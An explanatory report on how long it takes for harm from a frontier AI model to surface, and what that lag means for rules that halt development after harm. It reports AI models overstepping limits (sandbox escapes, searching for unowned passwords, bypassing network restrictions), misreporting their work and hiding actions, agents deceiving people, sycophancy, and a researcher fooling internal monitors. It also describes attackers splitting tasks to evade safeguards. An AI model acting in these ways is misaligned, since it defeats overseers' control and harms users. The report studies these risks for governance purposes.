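# The delay between training a frontier AI model and seeing its harm, and what it means for rules that halt development

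## What is the argument that harm shows up too late to act on?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these models, and each works on a more capable successor while people are still using its current one. Critics of this race, and lately some of the companies, have discussed ways to halt it. Some proposals call for a harm-based halt, which is a stop to training, use inside the companies or public release that takes effect only after an AI system does serious harm.

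A rule that halts AI development only after harm appears is attractive because it waits for proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI abilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may impose useless or damaging rules, and governments that wait may leave people exposed. A harm-based halt accepts the risk of waiting, and the main objection to it is that harm shows up too late to act on.

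1. The harm comes from a model that already exists, and usually from one already in use.
2. Time passes before the harm occurs, before anyone notices it, before investigators trace it to the model, and before a halt takes effect.
3. Companies keep training during that time, and their newest models help with the work.
4. So the halt meets a frontier that has moved on: at least one successor to the harmful model already exists.
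5. One of those successors may be the critical model, the first model whose failure nobody could reverse.

If the fifth statement is true, the halt has failed at its only purpose. The first three statements describe how the industry works and can be checked against dated records. The fourth follows only if the delay is longer than the time between one model and the next. The fifth is a guess about the future, and most of the disagreement is about that guess.

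The 2026 post *Beware delaying public deployment*, on a blog of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a similar argument. It describes a loop in which a company uses a model internally to develop a better one, releases the better one, and then uses it to develop the next. The post argues that by the time a model able to seize power reaches the public, its goals will already depend on the models that built it, and intervention will probably come too late.

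### How companies make and use a frontier model

Work on a frontier model begins with pretraining. The company feeds huge amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but is largely unrefined.

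Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Training and testing overlap, because developers alternate between them until the model meets their specifications. The report also found that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used. A company can therefore make a successor by training an existing base model further, without repeating the months of pretraining. This shortens the gap between models, and the fourth statement depends on that gap.

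Developers use their models internally for weeks or months before release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Staff test the model, write code with it and use it for AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses, including generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. It also cites OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases, which supports the claim that current models help to build their successors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release because a company's private choices about its best models shape what the public gets later, and when.

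At release, the company either sells access to the model on its own computers or publishes the weights for anyone to download. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. After release, models are updated, given new tools and eventually replaced. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* raises the possibility that companies will never release some future systems and will use them only internally.

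A model can act in the world well before any of this is finished. During training the company saves successive versions of the model, called checkpoints, and in reinforcement learning these checkpoints carry out tasks on real computers. A model repairing a program, for example, repeatedly opens files, runs commands and looks at the results, trying actions that nobody planned for. The usual protection is a sandbox, a sealed environment in which mistakes have no outside effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, treats the sandbox as essential, because a model exploring on a live website could trigger an irreversible action thousands of times overnight.

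However, *CheatBench* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reports that agents trained with reinforcement learning have broken out of sandboxes and attacked outside systems. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The research organisation METR had already pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests just before release do not catch a model misbehaving during training or internal use.

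### The five stages of the delay

The total delay runs from the end of the harmful model's training until the halt takes effect. It has five stages: training to release, release to harm, harm to discovery, discovery to attribution, and attribution to the halt taking effect.

The company largely controls how long it holds a model before release. Extra testing before release is cautious, but it can weaken a halt triggered by harm, because the company can use the model to build the next one during that time. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against delaying release unless development and internal use slow down as well, partly because society learns what the models can do through wide public use.

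How soon harm follows a model's release depends on its users. A criminal needs time to plan, and a later update or new tools can make an old model more dangerous than it was at release. People may discover the harm immediately, as when a power grid fails, or slowly, as when an intruder copies data and leaves no obvious damage.

Attribution means establishing that an AI model caused the harm or made it possible, and identifying which model it was. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an analysis of which disasters might prompt governments to act, describes how attribution could fail after an engineered pandemic. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and an engineered pathogen might carry no sign that AI helped to design it. The AI company may have deleted the relevant conversations or prefer to hide them, and a careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts and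 models. Open-weight models make tracing harder because people can run them without a company monitoring their use. Cyberattacks look easier to attribute. The analysis mentions a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the speed of the code changes revealed that AI was involved.

Then somebody has to order the halt and make it work. A company can stop its own computers in hours, but a halt across rival companies or countries requires agreement. The blogger Scott Alexander expects a slowdown to take a long time to coordinate, as he writes in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a 2026 post about an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The harm itself can lengthen this stage. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that a severe pandemic might absorb a government's attention while barely slowing AI development.

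When an unreleased model does the harm, the first two stages disappear and the other three remain. Attribution should be easier, because the company holds the records of what its model did. Discovery may be harder, because almost nobody outside the company can look. Charnock and colleagues write that policymakers cannot see enough to measure the risks of internal use. If the harmful model is a checkpoint, a fast enough halt can even stop it before its training ends.

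In a hypothetical example, a company finishes training Model A on 1 January, Model B on 1 May and Model C on 1 September, and expects to finish Model D the following January. In one version, criminals use the publicly released Model A to corrupt a hospital network's records. In the other, Model A escapes from a test on the last day of its training and does the same damage. Noticing the harm, tracing it to Model A and halting development take the same amount of time in both versions.

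| Stage | Harm after release | Harm before release |
|---|---|---|
| Training to release | 1 January to 1 March | none |
| Release to harm | 1 March to 1 June | none |
| Harm to discovery | 1 June to 1 July | 1 January to 1 February |
| Discovery to attribution | 1 July to 1 September | 1 February to 1 April |
| Attribution to effective halt | 1 September to 1 November | 1 April to 1 June |
| Total delay | 10 months | 5 months |
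| Successors already trained | B and C | B |
| Successor still in training | D | C |

In the first version, the halt interrupts Model D but comes too late to prevent Models B and C. In the second, it interrupts Model C as well. The halt comes one or two models too late because ordinary intervals add up, not because anyone was slow or negligent.

### What a halt can stop, and what can set it off

In the narrowest halt, a company withdraws one model from customers, its own staff or both. METR points out that this removes the risks of use but not the risk of theft, because the company still has the weights. It also doesn't stop the company from developing successors. In 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, and according to *Beware delaying public deployment* the controls did not delay development.

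A broader halt stops a company's training runs. Both leading American companies imposed one on themselves in 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Such a halt stops a successor that is already in training, but it doesn't stop competitors.

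Only a halt on all frontier training stops every company's next model, and it requires the most agreement. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism of this kind, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even this halt would leave finished models in place, and companies could still get better results from them by using more computing power for each task. A rule against training is therefore weaker than it sounds unless it also covers the internal use of models.

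Harm is only one possible trigger for a halt in development. Another is a precursor, an event that does little or no damage but shows that a damaging one has become likely, such as a model escaping its sandbox without touching anything important. A halt triggered by a precursor doesn't have to wait for serious harm, but somebody still has to notice the event and understand it.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, measured by tests, at which a company or regulator must act whether or not harm has occurred. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of twelve companies' published policies. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting plans to release a model, and eight set conditions for halting development. These commitments generally apply only if the company's safeguards are inadequate. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the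 Centre for the Governance of AI, would apply the idea across the industry. When one developer's model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities, that developer would pause, and the others would be notified and pause related work too.

Because a company can run tests during training, a capability threshold can trigger a halt before there is any harm to discover or trace. Evidence of harm comes later but is hard to dispute, whereas a threshold depends on the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

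### The critical model

A halt is meant to prevent a failure that nobody could undo, so whether its delay matters depends on the distance between the first model that does noticeable harm and the first whose failure is permanent, the critical model. In the example, suppose that criminals misuse the released Model A and the halt arrives on 1 November, after ten months of delay. The halt succeeds if Model D would have been the critical model. If Model C is the critical one, the halt fails, and it would have failed even with a delay of nine months.

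Warnings about advanced AI have long included this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on the subject, described in a TED talk the need to succeed on the "first critical try", because nobody would survive a fatal mistake to learn from it. He and Nate Soares later divided the problem into Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when it could do so if it preferred to. Engineers need methods that work in the second period but can test them only in the first.

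The most useful reply comes from *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an online discussion of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. On this view, if each new model is somewhat more capable than the last and each is deployed, a tendency to deceive or disobey would grow gradually, and people would see failures of increasing size long before a catastrophic one. It would be strange for a model to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If that is right, a halt triggered by harm would have several chances to work, and it could come a model or two late and still be in time. Others in the discussion answer that a model with no prospect of winning has little reason to reveal itself, so good behaviour before a model could win is weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

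In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares also write that a disaster people survive will almost necessarily come from a much weaker AI than the one they fear. Taken alone, this supports a halt triggered by harm, because it leaves a gap between the first harm and the critical model. But they are pessimistic about the response. They expect companies to blame the weak model's stupidity, or the criminal who used it, and to offer a more capable model as the fix.

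The visible damage may also come from a different model than the critical one. *Beware delaying public deployment* illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which an AI takes over a company's research in late 2027 and builds a successor with its own goals. By that December, company and government leaders defer to the successor. The killing starts in 2030, so a halt that waited for harm would come more than two years too late.

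## How long do companies have a model before the public does?

The first stage of the delay, from the end of training to release, is hard to measure because companies announce releases but seldom say when training ended. It is easier to find out when pretraining ended, when internal use began, or when outside testers received a copy. Intervals measured from these dates have different starting points, so it is easy to mistakenly compare intervals that measure different things.

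### Intervals for individual models

The two longest well-known intervals are both OpenAI's. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders put the end of GPT-4's pretraining about seven months before its release in March 2023. OpenAI still had to do post-training and most of the safety testing during those months, so the first stage, strictly defined, lasted less than seven months, although OpenAI had the base model throughout.

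Buck and Anders also write that OpenAI kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. They explain in a footnote that something called "Q*" existed by November 2023 and that o1 came out in September 2024. That count starts from a research project or an early prototype, so we can't use it to work out when o1's training ended.

For most later models, the best public evidence is the date outsiders first got access. miclchen collected these dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* from companies' and testers' own documents, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. An access date proves that the company had a working version by then, but not that it had finished training. GPT-4o's testers, for instance, received snapshots from different stages of its training.

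| Model | Clock starts | What that date marks | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 | End of pretraining | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023 or earlier | "Q*" already existed | September 12, 2024 (preview) | About 10 months |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | Outside testing begins | May 13, 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025 | Outside testers get a checkpoint | August 7, 2025 | 4 weeks |
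| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 13, 2025 | Outside testing begins | November 24, 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 24, 2026 | Outside testers get a checkpoint | February 5, 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | First general internal use | April 7, 2026 (selected partners only) | 6 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2, 2026 | Outside testing begins | Later in April 2026 | 1 to 4 weeks |

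The intervals seem to shrink even if we compare only the dates for outside testers. OpenAI began recruiting them about seven months before it released GPT-4, and they started work ten weeks before the release of GPT-4o and four weeks before that of GPT-5. But a company can shorten this interval by inviting testers later. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, and the twelve days in the table do not measure how long its staff had been using it.

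### Fifteen weeks with a new class of model

Claude Mythos Preview has the best public record, because Anthropic published the date on which its staff began to use it. The date appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. (A system card is a document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and safety tests.)

During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be much more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Staff could start using earlier models as soon as tests run during training looked acceptable, but Anthropic held this one back for a 24-hour review, which it had never done before. A team of safety and security staff ran about a dozen quick checks. They replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's own coding agents, tested whether the model would copy out its own weights, and looked for signs that it was deliberately underperforming on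 tests of dangerous abilities. They found no consistent hidden goals, though the model sometimes claimed to have taken steps that it had not. Research leaders approved the model, and general internal use began on February 24, 2026.

The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. Some of these versions searched for passwords they had not been given or got around limits on what they could change, and in rare cases they hid what they had done. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a sandbox. It did, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

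Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them. It found in a retrospective that a 24-hour window had encouraged testers to look for obvious failures, and that it had struggled to reproduce very long working sessions in automated tests. Limiting the model to a small group had also meant trying it in fewer settings. Rare behaviour shows up only with heavy use, which in this case came from Anthropic's own work.

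Anthropic changed the training several times in response, and considers the final version greatly improved. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk of the model itself taking harmful actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

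Training continued while staff used these early versions, so the total delay had not yet begun on February 24. In about 0.01% of its reinforcement learning episodes, the model also got past network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut on its task.

The public learned of the model on March 26, thirty days after internal use began, and only because of a leak. Fortune (2026) quoted a draft announcement in which Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. If an early version had done serious damage outside the company in the first half of March, investigators would have been looking for a model that hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew about.

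Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work. Maheshwari and colleagues use the six weeks before this announcement as their main example of a company using a model internally before announcing it. Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small group of companies.

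On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a successor to Mythos Preview and the first Mythos-class model available to the general public. The company's staff had begun using a Mythos-class model fifteen weeks earlier. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but it has extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead when Fable 5's filters detect cybersecurity work. Opus 4.8 also answers when another filter detects work on building frontier AI models, because Anthropic worries about speeding up less careful developers.

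So the public may still lack some of a model's abilities after its release. People could use Fable 5 for most purposes, but not to develop its successor, the use that matters most to the argument about halts. According to Bike4Mind's archive page for the system card, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, even this access stopped on June 12, when the US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models.

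### The risk report of February 24

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models, on the day it began using Mythos Preview internally. The report covers "all of our models, including those we run only internally", and names Opus 4.6 as the most capable of them and the one staff used most.

After the April system card revealed the date, readers on a public forum noticed the coincidence and asked whether the report should have covered Mythos Preview. Anthropic's safety policy requires its risk reports to include an internal model if the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic could argue that it had not yet determined this on February 24, but it had just put the model through an unprecedented review because of the progress it saw during training. Another reader doubted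 that the timing was tactical, since Anthropic could have avoided the question by starting internal use a day later.

Anthropic seems not to have answered directly. It came closest in the system card, where it assessed how Mythos Preview changed the February analysis and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Its policy requires such an update when it releases a significantly more capable model. That leaves open whether a risk report should describe a model that staff are about to start using. For six weeks, anyone relying on the February report had an out-of-date idea of what Anthropic was running.

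METR (2026) published an outside review of the report's section on automated research on May 8, more than ten weeks after the report came out. The review assessed an argument about Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic's staff had been using a stronger model the whole time. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that on the report's original evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, though it also took later evidence into account.

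Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, covered the period up to July 15. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

Buck and Anders argue that competition has made companies release their models sooner. OpenAI had a large lead when it held GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, and they doubt it could hold a leading model that long now. They estimate that a researcher who joined a frontier company would learn roughly as much as they would from seeing 2.5 months into the future. They admit this is a guess, but it is close to the median view of the company staff they asked. The estimate covers all kinds of private knowledge, including safety methods, so it does not directly measure how long companies hold their models.

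They expect the trend to reverse if one company pulls clearly ahead, perhaps because its models are speeding up its own research. That company would feel less pressure to release anything and could keep its best models for building better ones. Mythos Preview was already a partial exception to their account. They say Anthropic published the model's test results about a month after internal use began (six weeks by Anthropic's own dates), so outside researchers still had some idea of its abilities.

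Recent reporting suggests that the gap has widened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make the unreleased models safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

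The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But some evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models also caused the Hugging Face incident. These cases show that the companies had very strong private models, but not how many months ahead of the public models they were.

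Spokespeople for OpenAI and Anthropic did not dispute in their replies that the gap exists. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

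Buck and Anders predicted that the gap would grow because a single leader would have no need to release its models. If Mills' sources are right, it is growing for a different reason. In 2026 two close rivals were both holding models back, at least partly because they could not make them safe. For example, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. On September 1 OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Caution therefore lengthens the first stage and leaves the public with a weaker model than the company's staff can use.

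Some models are never released, so there is no interval to measure. In its August risk report, Anthropic described "Model 2", which it had no plans to release and which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The company told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory models that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). An unreleased model may therefore be an experiment, or too specialised or expensive to sell, rather than a finished product that the company is hiding.

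That explanation matters less for a halt than it might seem, because Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. On Anthropic's test of how well models could substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, as thezvi noted. Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models' abilities.

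Both accounts of the trend can be true because they measure different things. Buck and Anders mainly describe how quickly a company releases a model it means to release. Mills' sources compare the best model inside a company with the best one outside. A company could release every product within six weeks of finishing it and still have a much stronger research model it never releases. And if AI speeds up research, the same six weeks will cover a larger jump in ability.

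The second comparison matters more for a halt triggered by harm, because it shows what the company already has when a public model causes trouble. The table above mostly covers the first comparison, so its short recent intervals are weaker evidence against the objection than they look.

### What outsiders have been able to see

Outsiders learn about unreleased models mainly from leaks, company documents and invited testers, apart from the reports on internal use that some laws now require. Testers often get little time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research also had early access but declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations, according to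 miclchen.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, is the broadest outside look at internal models so far. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR tested the models on several benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. It also studied incidents the companies had privately reported to it.

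METR mainly examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

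METR also tested the companies' ability to notice such behaviour. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and with modest effort disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. The software could not read the researcher's notes, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately. METR judged that the most advanced models would find it very difficult to do the same, because they needed to reason in readable text to do hard tasks.

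This is reassuring about the models of early 2026, and it shows that outsiders can assess internal models if companies let them in. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its release. But even with access, METR did not publish its report until May 19, seven weeks after the end of the period it covered. In those seven weeks Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Three weeks after the report, Anthropic released Mythos 5. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so a good part of the time for which its reassurance holds had passed before the report came out.

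## How long after release does harm surface, and what has been trained by then?

In the best-dated cases, the first public news of harm came between nine days and fifteen months after the model's release. In all but the fastest, the company had already released a more capable model by then. The delay depends mostly on the kind of harm. Users notice at once when a chatbot threatens them, but spies need time to learn a new tool, and psychological harm can build up over months before anyone connects it to a chatbot.

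### A failure that users saw at once

Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished pretraining months earlier but had not yet released under its own name. Within days, users posted conversations in which the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted or threatened them. On February 14 it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The newspaper published the conversation on February 16, nine days after the launch. The next day, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation.

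Outsiders took longer to identify the model than to notice the problem. Microsoft had described it only as a next-generation model from OpenAI, and did not confirm that it was GPT-4 until March 14, almost four weeks after the article, when OpenAI released GPT-4 to its own customers.

The trouble may also have started before February. In November 2022, someone complained on a Microsoft support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney, which Microsoft was then testing on a small scale. It isn't clear that this version ran on GPT-4. If it did, a public warning about the model went almost unread for three months because hardly anyone was using the product.

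This case favours a harm-based halt more than any other here. OpenAI had nothing better on the market, and in April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A halt in mid-February would have come before any known successor. But the chatbot did little damage except to Microsoft's reputation, so it was at most a precursor to serious harm, and a rule that required serious harm would not have triggered a halt.

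### Harm that builds up over months

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork that autumn and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents found his conversations with the chatbot after his death, and on August 26 they brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It said in court that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, that he had evaded its safety measures, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

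If the parents are right, eleven months passed between the model's release and the death. They sued four and a half months later, nineteen days after OpenAI released GPT-5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine the results of many tests into a single score, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o has 129 points and GPT-5 has 150. For comparison, about 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which came out eight months later. A halt ordered on the day of the suit would have been too late to stop a much stronger model from reaching the public.

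Fifteen months may overstate the delay. OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly, so the model people used in the spring of 2025 differed somewhat from the one released a year earlier. If a later update made the model more dangerous, the count should start from that update.

One of those updates shows how much the kind of harm affects how soon it surfaces. On April 25, 2025, two weeks after Raine's death, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the same model he had used, in a way that made it flatter users and agree with bad ideas. People complained immediately, and OpenAI began to undo the change three days later. The sudden change in tone was obvious to millions of people at once, while the harm the Raines describe happened in one boy's private conversations, where only his family was in a position to find it.

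Harm appeared in the press somewhat sooner than in the courts. In June 2025 The New York Times reported on people who had developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT, one of whom police had shot dead. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on November 6, four of them over suicides, and GPT-5.1 came out a week later.

OpenAI could have looked for this kind of harm without waiting for a lawsuit, since it holds the conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as an example of what it calls a standing condition, a continuing harm that is mild in most cases, affects a large population and has no clear beginning or end. The paper also cites Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude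 conversations. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a serious potential to disempower the user (roughly, to weaken their judgement or grip on reality), but such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

Figures like these can reveal a problem sooner than a court can, but they don't establish its cause. Some people with psychosis would use a chatbot anyway, and OpenAI's percentage includes no comparison with similar people who don't. Gomez and colleagues had the same difficulty with psychological harm from chatbots, one of ten incidents on which they tested criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They could not tell whether the harm in any single conversation would have happened without the AI. The case met their criteria only after they grouped many minor interactions into one incident and judged the total harm.

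OpenAI was also slow to withdraw the model. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days, after users who had grown attached to it protested. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, more than five months after the Raines sued.

### Misuse by people who had to learn the tool

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that the group went after roughly 30 targets and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic told the public on November 13.

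The first interval, from the model's release to detection, was between six weeks and seven months. The range is wide because the group used Claude Code, which can run on several models. Anthropic launched Claude Code as a preview on February 24, 2025, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It released Claude Opus 4 on May 22 and Opus 4.1 on August 5, and Opus 4.1 was the newest model the group could have been using when Anthropic caught it.

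Some of that time went into preparation. The attackers built their own software around Claude Code so that it could carry out most of an attack with little supervision. They divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told the model that it was helping a security company test its clients' defences. None of this was possible on the day of release, and all of it takes trial and error. The group's start date is not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how long it spent learning and how long it spent attacking unnoticed.

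Anthropic spent about ten days after the discovery tracing the operation, banning accounts and warning victims. It could have ordered a halt itself in September, but a halt that depended on public knowledge would have had to wait until November. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29 and Haiku 4.5 on October 15. Outside testers received Opus 4.5 on November 13, the day Anthropic publicly disclosed the campaign. So Anthropic already had a working version of its next flagship model by the time anyone outside could have called for a halt over the campaign.

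Misuse in 2026 followed a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The perpetrators used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. With one exception, none used the more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models. According to the dates in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Fable 5 had come out in June and Fable 5.1 about nine days before the report. The Florida radio station WDBO quoted Anthropic as citing Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 as examples of its older models. If someone misused Sonnet 4.5, the public learned of it more than eleven months after that model's release.

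Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), an Axios summary, describes a weapons team in northern Yemen that used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The trade publication CyberScoop highlighted a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing hacking software.

The report can't show that serious misuse always comes from last year's models, because misusers had little opportunity to learn the new ones. Only selected partners had access to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was public for less than three months of the period, with filters against cybersecurity work. Anthropic is also the only source for these cases, and any operation it failed to notice is missing.

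Misusers may need less time than before. When one of the Yemeni team's guided rockets apparently failed in a test, the team returned within hours and asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. CyberScoop interprets the report as evidence that AI has erased the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If so, people will misuse new models sooner after release. That is bad for the victims, but a harm-based halt would then come sooner, when fewer successor models existed.

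The company's own reports add to the delay because they cover long periods. In another study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each ban was a response to one user and may have been quick, but nobody could see the pattern across all of them until the year was over.

The exception in the September report was the one recorded misuse of Anthropic's best models. It involved distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model to imitate it. WDBO quotes Anthropic's description of "an industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's abilities without permission. Halting Claude would not affect a copy, because Anthropic would not control it.

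According to Basu, researchers with a state-backed grant wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to make it spread more easily or evade the immune system. Claude refused the most sensitive requests, and the platform they were using passed them to another company's model with weaker safeguards. If such work led to an outbreak, investigators would have to use records from at least two companies to work out which model had helped with which step.

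### No database measures the interval

A larger sample would be better than a handful of well-known cases, and incident databases could provide one. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, records when an incident happened and when each news report about it appeared, but nobody seems to have published the typical time between the two.

Any estimate of the delay between release and harm based on the incident database would probably be too short, because the database includes only reported incidents and so misses the harm that takes longest to surface. As Gomez and colleagues note, it also accepts alleged harm, which is sensible for a public record but leaves some starting dates in dispute.

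Other harms have no single starting date. Gomez and colleagues discuss the sexualised fake images that people made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, without the consent of those depicted. At the peak, users were generating about 6,700 an hour. The researchers would rate a single image two or three on a five-point severity scale, and the whole episode four or five. The incident could therefore be dated from the first image or from the day the total became severe.

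The evidence so far consists of individual cases and is biased towards harms that were discovered. The nine-day delay for Bing is reliable, but the fifteen months for GPT-4o is only the longest delay anyone has been able to document, and some harm from models released in 2024 may still be unknown.

### Copies that nobody can recall

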